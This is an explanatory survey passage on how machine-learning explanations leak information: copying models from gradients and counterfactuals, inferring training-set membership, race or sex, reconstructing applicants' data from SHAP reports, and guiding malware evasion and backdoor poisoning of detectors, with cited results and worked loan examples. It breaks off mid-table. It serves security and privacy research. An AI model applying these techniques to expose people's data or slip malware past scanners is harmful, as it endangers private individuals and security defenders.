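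A copier who has no data can send pure noise, but it works better to train a second network, a generator, to invent inputs on which the copy and the original disagree, because those inputs are the most useful for training the copy. To improve the generator, the copier needs the gradient, which describes how the original's output would change if the input changed slightly. Earlier attacks estimated the gradient by sending extra queries with small random changes to the input. *MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) takes it from the explanation instead.

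With 20 million queries, Miura and colleagues' copy of a CIFAR-10 model reached 92.3% accuracy, compared with 80.6% for the same method without explanations. Oksuz and colleagues report in their survey that in a later version of the work, the explanation-assisted attack needed only 2.5 million queries to match what the older attack achieved with 20 million. They caution that even 2.5 million is a large number, so the result doesn't mean that every service that returns gradients is cheap to copy. The 2021 experiments also leave out the cost of failed runs, which a real attacker would have to pay. In a few runs the copy learned almost nothing, and Miura and colleagues stopped those runs after 10 million queries and started again.

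Many services smooth their gradients before showing them, for instance by averaging over slightly altered versions of the image. It isn't clear whether this hinders copying. Milli and colleagues found practically no difference between raw and smoothed gradients. In the later MEGEX experiments, smoothed gradients were useful for copying on two simpler image collections but less effective on CIFAR-10. Averaging blurs the signal that trains the generator, which may matter more on harder images, but nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

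### Counterfactuals and importance scores as training data

A neural network's decision boundary curves, so one counterfactual isn't enough to reconstruct it. But the counterfactual is still a useful training example for someone copying the network. Aïvodji and colleagues sent each record to the target model, collected the decision and the counterfactual, and trained a copy on both. Each query yields one example from each side of the boundary, even if nearly all real applicants fall on one side.

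They tested this mainly on Adult Income, a set of US census records from 1994, where the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The result depended on what the copier knew about the population:

| What the copier knew | Agreement after 1,000 queries |
|---|---|
| Had real records from the same source | 94–95% |
| Knew how common each value of each feature was | about 93% |
| Knew only the range of each feature | 84–86% |

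An ordinary attack with 8,059 queries and real records reached only 81%, but comparing the counterfactuals with it exaggerates their power. The ordinary copy predicted incomes correctly 76% of the time, and about 76% of the people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less, so it may have done little more than predict $50,000 or less for everyone. Against such a weak baseline, the 84–86% in the bottom row isn't impressive. The results of 93% and above are, though a better-trained baseline would probably have narrowed the gap.

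Copies improved further when the service returned several different counterfactuals per query, which an applicant looking for a practical option would also want. Knowing the target's architecture gave no significant advantage.

Feature-importance scores can help a copier choose the next query. *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) used them this way to attack decision trees, logistic regression and other fairly simple models. A LIME report lists the features that mattered most in a decision and gives limits for them, such as feature *a* being below 1.6. The copier alters a known record around those limits, sends it to the model and adds the reply to the copy's training set. A SHAP report is less helpful because it identifies the important features but not the limits.

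An attacker needed 100 queries to make a close copy of a logistic regression trained on breast-cancer data. The earlier attack used for comparison has no published query count for that dataset, so the saving is unknown. LIME and SHAP scores for individual pixels helped little in copying an image model. This makes sense because one pixel means very little on its own, while one field in a loan application can decide the outcome. Copying complex trees also required a larger and more varied set of starting records.

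### Rebuilding decision trees and forests exactly

These attacks on complex models all produce an approximation, and the copier can't be sure how good it is. But *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) showed that a copier can reproduce a decision tree's outputs for every possible input and know when the copy is complete.

A decision tree asks a series of threshold questions, such as whether income is above some figure. The thresholds cut the space of possible applicants into boxes, and everyone in a box gets the same answer. Suppose a lender approves people whose income is above 0.4 and whose debt is at most 0.7, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack then goes like this:

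1. The copier asks about the middle of the whole space, with debt and income both at 0.5. The lender approves, and the closest counterfactual lowers income to 0.4. The copier has found a threshold and splits the space there.
2. In the low-income box, the copier asks about the middle point. The lender declines it and finds no counterfactual inside the box, so everyone in the box must be declined.
3. In the high-income box, the lender approves the middle point, and the closest counterfactual raises debt to 0.7. The copier splits the box there.
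4. One query in each of the two new boxes finds no counterfactual, which settles both.

Five queries have recovered the whole model. The outsider can be certain of the decision throughout a box because the lender has replied that no counterfactual exists there. Yes-or-no answers alone could never give that certainty, because an untested point inside the box might get a different decision.

#### What the attack costs

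Even someone who already knew the tree would need at least 2n + 1 queries to confirm n thresholds, which is five for the two thresholds here. A copier needs seven if the first threshold they happen to find matters in only part of the space, because splitting there leaves the other threshold in both halves. Khouna and colleagues prove that no method that splits the space this way can guarantee better.

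In the worst case, the number of queries rises steeply with the number of features. If n thresholds are spread evenly over p features, it can grow like (n/p)ᵖ. Twenty thresholds on two features give about 100 queries, but fifty thresholds on ten features give 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million. This happens when the model resembles a chessboard, with a different answer in every square.

Real models were far easier to copy. Khouna and colleagues tested random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records from Florida that researchers use to predict reoffending. A forest also divides the space into boxes, so the same attack works. The attack needed an average of 74 queries to rebuild forests of five trees exactly, and 148 for forests of fifty trees with over 9,000 nodes between them. On average, doubling the number of nodes required about 30% more queries,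 because the trees in a big forest largely repeat one another.

Khouna and colleagues also gave the attacks of Aïvodji and *DualCF* 3,000 queries each. These older attacks reached 98–100% agreement with the forests, without any guarantee. The real gap is smaller than the difference in query counts, because 3,000 was a fixed allowance, not the number the older attacks needed. Still, the new attack did better at every query budget.

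COMPAS is also a small problem. Khouna and colleagues used only five of its features, three of them yes-or-no, so there are relatively few distinct cases. When they attacked single trees on datasets with more features, the attack usually needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than the previous exact method, which relied on the service revealing which branch each case ended up in. The advantage was smaller for large trees on the datasets with the most features.

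The attack requires the service to find the true closest counterfactual, search only within a box the copier chooses, and report when the box contains none. A bank's refusal letter meets none of these requirements. An online tool that lets customers fix some features and limit others would come closer.

An owner might respond by returning approximate counterfactuals instead of exact ones. That would defeat the exact attack but could help cruder attacks. In most of Khouna and colleagues' tests, copies trained on approximate counterfactuals agreed with the target more than copies trained on exact ones did. They suggest this is because approximate counterfactuals are more varied, while exact ones all lie close to the boundary.

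### How much of the gain comes from the explanation

Many of these comparisons don't isolate how much extra information the explanations leak, because the copier with explanations also used a different type of copy or had more data. For this reason, Oksuz and colleagues decided not to rank the 13 extraction studies they found.

They single out a 2022 attack by Anli Yan and colleagues as a cleaner test, because it compares copies trained with and without explanations under the same design. The explanations raised the copy's accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on MNIST's handwritten digits, 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100, which has more categories. These results don't necessarily conflict with Milli and colleagues' finding that explanations help less with complex models. Milli and colleagues counted the queries saved, while Yan and colleagues measured accuracy, and a copy that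 is already nearly perfect on MNIST has little room to improve.

In a follow-up, the service provided no explanations, but the copier worked them out from the target's ordinary answers and kept part of the advantage. Most of the evidence comes from tabular data and images. One of the few exceptions is a 2025 attack on models that classify graphs, where explanations raised agreement by up to 11.59 points on one dataset. The results varied by model and explanation method. A later section covers the separate problem of copying language models from their written reasoning.

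The case that explanations make a model much easier to copy is therefore strongest for simple models. For linear rules and decision trees, it relies on proofs about what information a reply contains, and doesn't depend on how well somebody trained a baseline.

### What an attacker does with the copy

Once the copy works, the owner can no longer watch, limit or charge for the attacker's queries to it. Query limits may not prevent the copying either. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that their attack sends few queries and could send them all in one batch or spread them over several accounts.

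A copy also lets the attacker ask questions that the owner would never answer. The lender might use a counterfactual to tell the applicant with (1, 2, 3) to raise a. Somebody who has the rule can see that raising c from 3 to 5 would also work, and can pick whichever number is easier to fake. With a copied decision tree, the attacker knows the exact thresholds. If debt has to be at most 0.7 of the credit limit, a borrower at 0.75 can ask for a limit just high enough to bring the ratio down to 0.7. To evade detection, the attacker computes gradients on the copy, alters a spam message or an image until the copy misclassifies it, and only then sends it to the real system.

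Only one person has to copy the model. A fraudster may not bother to submit the thirty test applications needed to learn a bank's rule, but could buy the rule from someone who has already learned it.

High average agreement doesn't guarantee that cheating will succeed. A copy that agrees with the original on 93% of typical cases probably makes most of its mistakes near the boundary, where someone trying to barely pass would aim. They can allow for this by overshooting, say by raising c to 6 instead of 5, if the extra is easy to fake. An exact copy makes overshooting unnecessary. It also matches the original on unusual inputs, which ordinary tests of agreement rarely include and where loopholes are likely to be.

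Some attackers don't need to copy the target model. Fenaux and colleagues fooled image models with attacks designed using separately trained substitute models, without extracting anything from the target. Anyone can download photographs to train such a substitute, but a lender's repayment records are not public. An outsider who wants to predict the lender's decisions therefore has to learn from its replies, and an explanation can save a lot of that work.

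## How explanations expose personal data

A lender holds the records of past borrowers, which it used to train its model, and the new applications that the model scores. Explanations can leak the borrowers' records through membership inference and the applicants' data through model inversion.

Both leaks harm people by exposing private information, such as a stranger's income, but neither makes the lender's decisions easier to manipulate. In the simplest case, an attacker needs the model's weights to turn a SHAP report back into an application, and anyone who has the weights already knows how to game the rule. The experiments below are therefore evidence that explanations leak personal data, not that they help people get loans they shouldn't.

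### Why membership shows, and how to measure it

Models often fit their training records better than new ones, a problem called overfitting. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, trained models on Texas hospital records to predict which procedure a patient had. The models were right about 98% of the patients in the training data and 52% of the others. Even without an explanation, an attacker who has somebody's record can check how well the model does on it and use this gap to guess whether the record was in the training data.

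Most attacks score each record by how much it looks like a training record. A common measure of success is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen record from outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

The AUC is an average, so it can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose an attack identifies 1% of the members with certainty and does no better than chance on everyone else. Its AUC is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, which looks harmless even though that 1% have lost their privacy completely.

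Researchers therefore also report what share of members an attack finds at a low false-positive rate, meaning that it wrongly flags only 1% or 0.1% of non-members. The rate has to be low because most people an attacker might check were never in the training data. If 100 of 10,000 candidates were in it, an attack that finds 5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate flags 5 members and 99 non-members. An attack that finds the same 5 members at a 0.1% rate flags only about 10 non-members, which makes its list much more useful to a blackmailer.

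### The size of the gradient

Training pushes the decision boundary away from the training records, so a model's predictions on them tend to be confident. When a prediction is confident, a small change in the input hardly affects the output, so the gradient is small.

The loan rule shows this if the lender uses a logistic function to convert its score into a probability of repayment, f. The gradient is then the weights times f(1 − f). It is (0.48, 0.16, 0.16) for an applicant with f = 0.2, but only about (0.06, 0.02, 0.02) when the model is much surer, at f = 0.02.

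Shokri and colleagues turned this into an attack. They measured the variance of the numbers in the gradient and labelled a record a member of the training set if the variance was below a threshold. An attacker can set the threshold by training surrogate models on similar data, where they know which records are members. A threshold set using three surrogates worked almost as well as the best possible one.

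The attack succeeded on the Texas hospital records and on a set of shopping histories. It failed on two image collections, where the gradient's variance differs greatly between images. It also failed on census incomes and diabetic patients' records, as did every other membership attack tested on them. The models trained on those two datasets had barely overfitted. The census model, for instance, was 85% accurate on both training records and new ones.

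Explanations added nothing when the attacker already knew the model's loss, which measures how far its output was from the true answer. Shokri and colleagues found that combining sources of information did no better than using the strongest one alone. The loan rule suggests why, because the size of its gradient depends only on f. An attacker who can already see f learns nothing more about the model's confidence from the gradient. The gradient helps an attacker most when the service returns only a decision and an explanation.

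Attacks on LIME and on smoothed gradients did no better than guessing. Both methods query the model on artificial inputs, and Shokri and colleagues suspect that the model's behaviour on these inputs has little to do with its training data. This result doesn't reassure them, because a faithful explanation should reflect any record the model has memorised. The evidence on LIME is also limited. LIME is slow to compute, so they tested it on models trained on only 1,000 records, and at that size even the gradient attack failed on the shopping data.

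### The distance to the counterfactual

If training pushes the boundary away from past borrowers, a past borrower should need a bigger change than a similar stranger to flip the decision. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022) used this idea to build an attack in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*. The attacker needs one counterfactual for the person and measures how far it is from their record. In a more refined version, the attacker also trains surrogate models on other people's data to estimate the distance expected if the person was not in the training set.

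They tried this on three datasets, with up to three ways of generating counterfactuals. The attack worked best on data about home-equity credit lines, with an AUC of 0.679. At a 1% false-positive rate, it found 5.13% of members, where guessing would find 1%. On the census and diabetes data, the AUC was always between 0.49 and 0.52, about the same as guessing.

Even the best result contradicted the theory, because members had nearer counterfactuals than non-members. The method in that test uses a generative model to find realistic counterfactuals, and such models tend to produce outputs that resemble their training data. An attacker who assumed that members' counterfactuals are farther away would have picked the wrong people. They could avoid this mistake by first testing the method on their own surrogates, but only if they knew which method the lender used.

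Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals leak a substantial amount of personal information. That seems too strong for the real datasets, all of which had fewer than 50 features. The attack did much better on artificial data with thousands of features, where it beat attacks with access to the model's loss. *Explanations Leak* (2026), by Oksuz and colleagues, reports that adding counterfactuals raised the accuracy of a membership attack on recordings of brain activity from 58% to 77%. Because accuracy is an average, this doesn't show how many people an attacker could identify with few false alarms.

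### How quickly the model loses confidence

An attacker can also use an explanation to decide how to probe the model. In 2024, Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *Please Tell Me More*, did this with image classifiers and seven explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP. Each method scores the pixels of an image by importance. The attack has four steps:

1. Blot out the most important pixels a few at a time, filling each gap with a blend of the neighbouring pixels.
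2. Record how the model's confidence falls.
3. Repeat this with the least important pixels.
4. Give both sets of results to an attack model, trained on a surrogate, which decides whether the image was in the training data.

Removing an image's important pixels tends to lower the model's confidence faster if the model was trained on that image. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model relies more heavily on the key parts of its training images. Confidence fell faster for training images even when the model had similarly small losses on them and on other images.

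To find out how much the explanations contributed, the researchers also ran the attack without them, blotting out patches of similar-looking pixels instead. The table gives the share of members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

| Image collection | Best older attack, no explanations | New attack, no explanations | New attack, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 1.1% | 3.9% | 4.3–5.2% |
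| CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.0–1.3% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.8–2.2% |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.6–1.4% |

On CIFAR-100, most of the improvement came from the new way of probing the model. The AUC was 0.935 without explanations and 0.932 to 0.940 with them, so on average the explanations made almost no difference. On CINIC-10, the new attack was no better than the older ones when it had no explanations, but with explanations it found about four times as many members.

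The explanations also had to come from the target model to help the attack. When Liu and colleagues used explanations of their own surrogate, the AUC on CIFAR-100 was 0.915 to 0.931 and the attack found 2.2–3.7% of members, slightly worse than with no explanations. An attack model given only the importance maps was right about half the time, the same as random guessing.

A determined attacker may have better options than explanations. One older method trains hundreds of surrogate models to learn how the target model should treat each image depending on whether it was in the training data. With 256 surrogates, this method found 7.2% of the CIFAR-10 images used in training, and adding explanations raised this to 8.3%. With 16 surrogates, explanations helped more, raising the share from 1.1% to 2.6%. Explanations seem to help most when the attacker has little computing power.

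The main models in these tests had overfitted badly. The CIFAR-100 model labelled every training image correctly but only 45% of new ones, and few companies would deploy a model like that. But Liu and colleagues repeated the test on a road-sign model that got 91% of new images right, and their attack still beat the older ones.

### Explanations that contain training records

Some explanations reveal training data directly. One method explains a decision by listing the training records that influenced it most. A training record often strongly influences the model's output for that same record, so an attacker can submit somebody's record and check whether the explanation lists it. Shokri and colleagues tested this on small models trained on about 2,000 records each. When the service listed the five most influential records, this check exposed 63% of the diabetic patients in the training data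 and 21% of the people in the census data.

Unusual people were often more exposed. The check revealed every patient under ten, who made up only 0.2% of the hospital data. Asian American patients were somewhat more exposed than white patients. An exception was Black people in the census data, who were less exposed than average.

Counterfactuals can be real records too. To avoid suggesting an impossible combination of age, income and job, a lender may pick the counterfactual from its past customers. The refused applicant then receives another person's record. *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy* (Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on this kind of counterfactual and six other explanation methods. All seven allowed membership inference, and four allowed the attacker to extract training data. Müssener and colleagues deliberately chose methods whose output contains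 unprocessed values from the training data, so their results don't show that every explanation method leaks.

Simple models can also expose their training data. Allana and colleagues describe a study by Naretto and colleagues, who found that membership inference worked better on decision trees and on simplified models built to explain complex ones than on the complex models themselves. An owner who publishes a simplified model to avoid exposing the original may therefore make the privacy problem worse.

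### Recovering what somebody submitted

Suppose the applicant with (1, 2, 3) complains online about the refusal and posts the SHAP report, (−3, 0, +1), but not the application. A stranger who wants to know what was in the application can get the weights, 3, 1 and 1, from the reports on two invented applications, just as someone copying the model would. The same reports give the averages. If one of the invented applications has b = 3, its SHAP value for b is +1. Since b has a weight of 1, its average must be 2, and the same calculation gives averages of 2 for a and c.

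A SHAP value in this model is the weight times the distance from the average. Turned round, that is

value = average + SHAP value ÷ weight.

So the applicant's figures are

- a = 2 + (−3)/3 = 1
- b = 2 + 0/1 = 2
- c = 2 + 1/1 = 3

The stranger has recovered the whole application. Even the zero for b is informative, because someone who knows the weight can work out that the applicant is exactly average on b. A feature stays hidden only if its weight is zero, since every value then produces the same report.

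Oksuz and colleagues report that Toma and Kikuchi showed that this exact recovery works for linear regression models in general, if the SHAP values are exact. Commercial services usually return approximations, though. In a more complicated model, the SHAP value for one feature also depends on the person's other features, so there is no simple formula to reverse.

Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, showed that an attacker can learn to reconstruct a person's record from the explanation of a model's output. They tested the attack on explanation tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM, using four types of model and six real datasets. In one version, the attacker submitted 100 records similar to the victim's and used the resulting explanations to train a model that predicts a record from its explanation. That model's reconstructions were off by 10% on average.

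An attacker with no such records can send random inputs instead. This works because the SHAP values of important features often rise roughly in line with the features themselves. Luo and colleagues used 100 random queries to recover at least 30% of the features, with an average error of 14%. As in the loan example, the features that mattered most to the model were the easiest to recover. For a loan, those probably include income and debt, which people would most want to keep private.

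An average error of 10% may be less impressive than it sounds, because somebody with similar records already knows what a typical applicant looks like and could guess many values fairly well without a report. Oksuz and colleagues recommend stating how much an attack improves on such guesses.

The attacker also has to obtain the victim's report. Customers share these reports, and Luo and colleagues point out that companies also send explanations to outside firms for analysis and may not realise how sensitive they are. Some reports print the person's data next to the SHAP values, so anyone who obtains one can read that data. A lender would be wise to protect its explanations as carefully as the loan applications.

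Explanations of images are risky for a similar reason. A map of the important pixels preserves some of the picture's layout. Oksuz and colleagues describe experiments by Zhao and colleagues, who reconstructed images more accurately from the model's output and such a map than from the output alone. When the service offered no explanations, they could still improve their reconstructions by training a surrogate model to imitate such explanations.

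### Inferring race or sex

A lender might leave race and sex out of its model to avoid discrimination. Duddu and Boutet (2022) found in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations* that explanations can reveal them anyway. They trained a classifier to guess a person's race or sex from the explanation of a decision about them, and tested it on four datasets and four types of model. The classifier worked even when the model had never received the attribute, because other features act as proxies for it. For example, if a lender's report shows that an applicant's postcode counted heavily against them, it narrows down where they live, which may be a good clue to their race.

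The explanation revealed more than the model's prediction, and giving the attacker both didn't make the attack more successful than the explanation alone. This is plausible because a prediction may be a single number, while an explanation contains a number for each feature.

High accuracy can be misleading. In the census data that Shokri and colleagues used, 86% of the people are white, so an attacker who always guessed "white" would be right 86% of the time. An attack has to beat that figure before it reveals anything. An attacker who already knows the applicant's postcode and job could also guess from those, and would gain less from the explanation.

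The same link between explanations and race could help an auditor. If a model's explanations differ systematically between Black and white applicants, the auditor has a reason to check whether proxies for race are affecting its decisions.

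## Whether explanations help attackers evade a detector

Virus scanners, spam filters and network intrusion alarms are detectors, which are models meant to distinguish harmful inputs from harmless ones. To evade one, an attacker has to alter a harmful input enough that the model classifies it as harmless, while keeping it harmful. For example, a malware author can't evade a scanner by deleting the code that steals passwords, because the malware would then no longer steal them.

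### What an importance ranking tells an attacker

Suppose a scanner checks 1,000 features of a program, and ten of them lead it to flag a particular piece of malware. The malware's author can change 20 features without breaking the program. If they pick 20 at random, they will change an average of 0.2 of the ten that matter (20 × 10 ÷ 1,000). A feature-importance report lists all ten. It also shows which features make the malware look less suspicious, so the author knows to leave those alone.

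The report doesn't show which features the malware author can change, though, and the most important one may be one the malware needs to work. Picking features at random is also a poor benchmark, because anyone can collect harmless and malicious programs and count which features are common in one group and rare in the other. An explanation helps an attacker only to the extent that it works better than this count.

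A ranking can also guide data poisoning, which means planting records in a model's training data so that the model learns something false. The attacker uses the ranking to find the most influential features and plants a misleading pattern in them.

The detector's owner can stop releasing the ranking, but withholding explanations achieves nothing if the attacker computes the ranking. In that case, the premise that attackers have no similarly easy way to get the knowledge is false.

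### Malware that hides from scanners

One of the fairest comparisons comes from Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks*. They trained detectors on 5,560 malicious and 5,560 harmless Android apps, then used the detectors' SHAP values to choose 75 features to change in each malicious app. For comparison, they also chose 75 features by counting how often each one occurs in harmless and in malicious apps. The changes didn't affect what the apps did. Sun and colleagues tested the altered apps on their own detectors and on 60 commercial antivirus engines.

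| | Original malware | Altered using counts | Altered using SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share caught by a tree-based detector | 96.9% | 76.9% | 14.4% |
| Antivirus engines that caught it, out of 60 | 33.7 | 27.4 | 23.3 |

SHAP helped a great deal against the tree-based detector, which the attacker could inspect in full, but less against the antivirus engines, which the attacker couldn't inspect. Counting alone fooled an average of 6.3 engines that had caught the original malware, and SHAP added another 4.0, so about 60% of the effect required no explanation. The paper's introduction says that the attack bypasses 36.69 of the 60 engines, but 26.31 engines had missed the malware before anyone altered it.

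The antivirus companies had given the attacker no explanations. The SHAP values came from detectors that Sun and colleagues had built from a public collection of apps, and a real attacker could do the same. Calculating them took about six hours, compared with ten seconds for the counts, but that is little time for anyone who plans to release a lot of malware.

In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, Amich and Eshete (2021) ran existing attacks with and without explanations on seven malware detectors and a model that classifies handwritten digits. Without explanations, an average of 36% of an attack's changes worked against the attacker by pushing the model towards the right answer. The guided attacks changed only features that LIME or SHAP showed to be supporting the right answer, and they lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 13.4 percentage points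 more than the unguided attacks did.

The attacker again computed the explanations, this time from the target's answers. The gain is probably an upper estimate for real malware, because Amich and Eshete altered lists of feature values without building programs to match, and some of the combinations might be impossible in a working program. For most of the detectors that watch what a program does when it runs, the guided attack reduced accuracy to zero, but it improved on the unguided attack by at most 21 points because the unguided attack had already caused most of the drop.

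A more recent paper, *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors using Control Flow Graphs* (Wheeler, Aryal and Gupta, 2026), makes no such comparison. It targeted a language model that reads the names of the functions a program calls. The attacker had full access to the model, calculated how much each name contributed to a verdict of "malicious", and replaced the incriminating names with invented ones. On a dataset of about 148,000 files, the attack succeeded 62–70% of the time, depending on how many rounds it ran.

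The paper also gives success rates of 85–97%, but these exclude the 24–31% of malicious files that the attack couldn't alter because none of their function names counted towards "malicious" on balance. Wheeler and colleagues didn't try replacing names at random. Unfamiliar names might confuse this detector wherever they appear, in which case the explanation would have contributed little to the attack's success. They also altered only the list of names, and they acknowledge that turning the altered list back into a working program may be difficult.

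An attacker with full access to a model hardly needs an explanation, because they can compute the gradient and follow it. *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (2026) proposes a SHAP-based attack on image models as an alternative to the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack that uses the gradient alone. Both attacks require the attacker to have the model.

### Poisoning a scanner's training data

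Security companies train malware detectors partly on files that the public submits, so an attacker can submit some too. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020), Severi, Meyer and colleagues studied an attacker who submits harmless programs that share an unusual pattern of feature values. The company correctly labels these programs as harmless, and the detector learns to treat the pattern as a sign of safety. The attacker then puts the pattern into malware.

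Severi and colleagues tested an attack that used SHAP values to help choose a pattern of features to plant in a detector's training files. The public dataset had 600,000 labelled training files, with 2,351 features per file. When the attacker had full access to a tree-based detector, planting an eight-feature pattern in 1% of the training files made the detector miss more than 97% of the malware containing that pattern. A clean detector had caught all of it. The poisoned detector's accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 points on average, so its owner would have had little reason to suspect the attack.

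The attack also worked without access to the detector. Severi and colleagues computed SHAP values on a neural network and used them to poison the tree-based detector. With a pattern of 16 features, the detector's accuracy on marked malware still fell by about 82 percentage points. The neural network used the same kind of features as the detector, which an outsider might not be able to replicate. In another test, an attacker who knew the type of model but had only a fifth of the training data did almost as well as one who had all of it.

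Practical limits on changing files hurt the attacker more. Severi and colleagues' tool could reliably change only 17 of the 2,351 features in a working Windows program. When the attacker was restricted to those features and to a surrogate, the detectors caught about 55% of marked malware, which is far more than 3% but still a serious failure for a security product.

These results show how well the guided attack works but don't isolate SHAP's contribution. Looking at a service that controls the explanations helps with that.

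### When the service hands out the explanation

In *XRAND*, Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of poisoning attack on an online malware detector that returns SHAP values with every answer. The attacker submits files, adds up the SHAP values and picks the features that count most towards "harmless". With 1% of the training data poisoned, 77.8% of the marked malware got past a tree-based detector.

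Nguyen and colleagues then made the service randomly swap some of the most important features with less important ones before reporting them. The attack's success rate fell to 10.2%. In the example they show, fewer than ten of the 2,351 reported values changed noticeably, so an honest user would have seen almost the same explanation.

This comes close to measuring marginal leakage, since only the explanation changed while the detector and the attack stayed the same. But the attacker who got the altered explanation was worse off than one who got none, because they trusted misleading information. An attacker without an explanation would have looked for another source. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't look elsewhere, but Severi and colleagues' attacker successfully used a surrogate. The 68-point difference therefore measures how much the service's explanations help an attacker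 who relies on them completely.

The evidence from images is weaker. *XSub* (Vu, Lai and Nguyen, 2024) also assumes a service that returns SHAP values. Its attack replaces the most important pixels in a picture with the most important pixels from a picture of something else. On the small CIFAR-10 photographs, changing a single pixel fooled the model between 10% and 80% of the time. The higher figure depends on multiplying pixel values by up to 100, which, unless the result is clipped, produces values far too large for an ordinary image file to store. Changing 90 of the 1,024 pixels fooled the model up to 96% of the time, but changes on that scale are visible.

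Vu and colleagues compared their attack only with an earlier one, which also used explanations and succeeded 29% of the time. This comparison doesn't show how much the explanations helped, because changing random pixels just as drastically might also have fooled the model fairly often.

### Computing the explanation from the answers

Attackers may still be able to get SHAP values after a company stops publishing them. Some versions of SHAP need only a model's outputs, so anyone who can send enough queries can calculate approximate values. Khazanchi, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2024), in *MISLEAD*, designed an evasion attack based on this. One of their targets was a model trained on about 41,000 records from a bank's marketing campaign, with 20 features each. The attacker saw only the model's predictions, computed SHAP values from them, and used those values to decide whether to raise or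 lower each feature.

Attackers need many queries to work out explanations for themselves. Calculating exact Shapley values for 20 features involves 2²⁰ combinations of known and unknown features, which is over a million, so in practice attackers approximate the values by sampling some of the combinations. Whether withholding explanations is worthwhile therefore depends on how easily attackers can query the model. If a virus scanner runs on the attacker's own computer, queries take very little effort and the company may never see them. But if every query is a real loan application, nobody is going to send thousands, so an explanation gives the applicant information they couldn't have worked out themselves.

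Online services can limit how many queries each user sends, but public models can reduce the number an attacker needs. According to *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), an attacker who sees only an image model's labels generally needs 10,000 to 50,000 queries to make it give a particular wrong answer. The paper used CLIP, a freely available image model, to prepare altered pictures in advance, then started an existing attack from those pictures. The average number of queries fell from 10,522 to 2,350, and half of the pictures needed no more than 12.

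A limit of 100 queries per user would have stopped a typical attack of the older kind, but half of these newer attacks would still have succeeded. The attacker got no explanations from the target and learned most of what they needed from a model that anyone can download. Outsiders have no such substitute for a lender's model, so this method mainly threatens models that do common tasks, such as recognising objects in photographs.

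### Defences that only hid the gradient

Some early defences for image models seemed to work because they made the gradient useless to attackers. The models were about as easy to fool as before, but the standard attacks could no longer find inputs that fooled them.

The loan rule shows how this can happen. Suppose the lender rounds a, b and c to whole numbers before computing 3a + b + c. A tiny change to any of them usually leaves the score the same, so the gradient is (0, 0, 0) almost everywhere and gives an attacker no direction to follow. But raising a from 1 to 2 still adds 3 points, which an applicant can discover by trying a bigger change. An applicant who has the rule itself can also ignore the rounding and calculate the gradient of 3a + b + c, which is again (3, 1, 1).

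Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) showed in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* that attackers can fool a model without its gradient. They queried the model with many slightly different versions of an image and used its answers to estimate how to change the image. This took 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier methods. They then made Google's commercial image-recognition service give a wrong answer they had chosen, although the service revealed only part of its output and no gradients.

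In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recently published defences. Seven relied on hiding or scrambling the gradient, whether or not their designers had intended it. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, for instance by using a smooth approximation in place of a step that obscured the gradient. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

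This is good evidence that hiding the gradient is no substitute for making a model harder to fool, but weaker evidence that releasing gradients does no harm. The attackers in the 2018 study had direct access to the models and could compute whatever they liked, which a customer of an online service can't do. A published gradient can greatly reduce the number of queries that customer needs, as it does for someone copying the model.

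### Whether to reveal that a model has a defence

An owner who has made a model harder to fool might keep that secret. The study by Fenaux and colleagues, described earlier, found that this secrecy made an average difference of less than half a percentage point. Of the study's 181 models, 89 had defences, mostly from published research on resisting altered images. The attacker plans each attack on a surrogate and makes changes too small to notice, altering each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet.

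The table shows the average share of images that the target models got wrong.

| Target model | No attack | Attack planned on undefended surrogate | Attack planned on defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 20.4% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.3% |

Attacks worked best when the surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended. Switching to a defended surrogate increased the damage to defended models from 2.5 to 8.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from 1.7 to 4.0 on ImageNet. The surrogate's defence didn't have to be the same as the target's, or even particularly good. Keeping a defence secret therefore looks useful, since an attacker who doesn't know about it might choose an undefended surrogate.

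#### Choosing in secret and choosing in public

Fenaux and colleagues compared two games to measure the value of secrecy. In the first, the owner decides whether to deploy a defended model and the attacker decides which kind of surrogate to use, without either knowing the other's choice. In the second, the owner chooses first and announces the choice. In both games, the attacker tries to maximize the target's errors and the owner tries to minimize them.

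For an attack called VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the target's error rates are:

| | Owner deploys an undefended model | Owner deploys a defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses an undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
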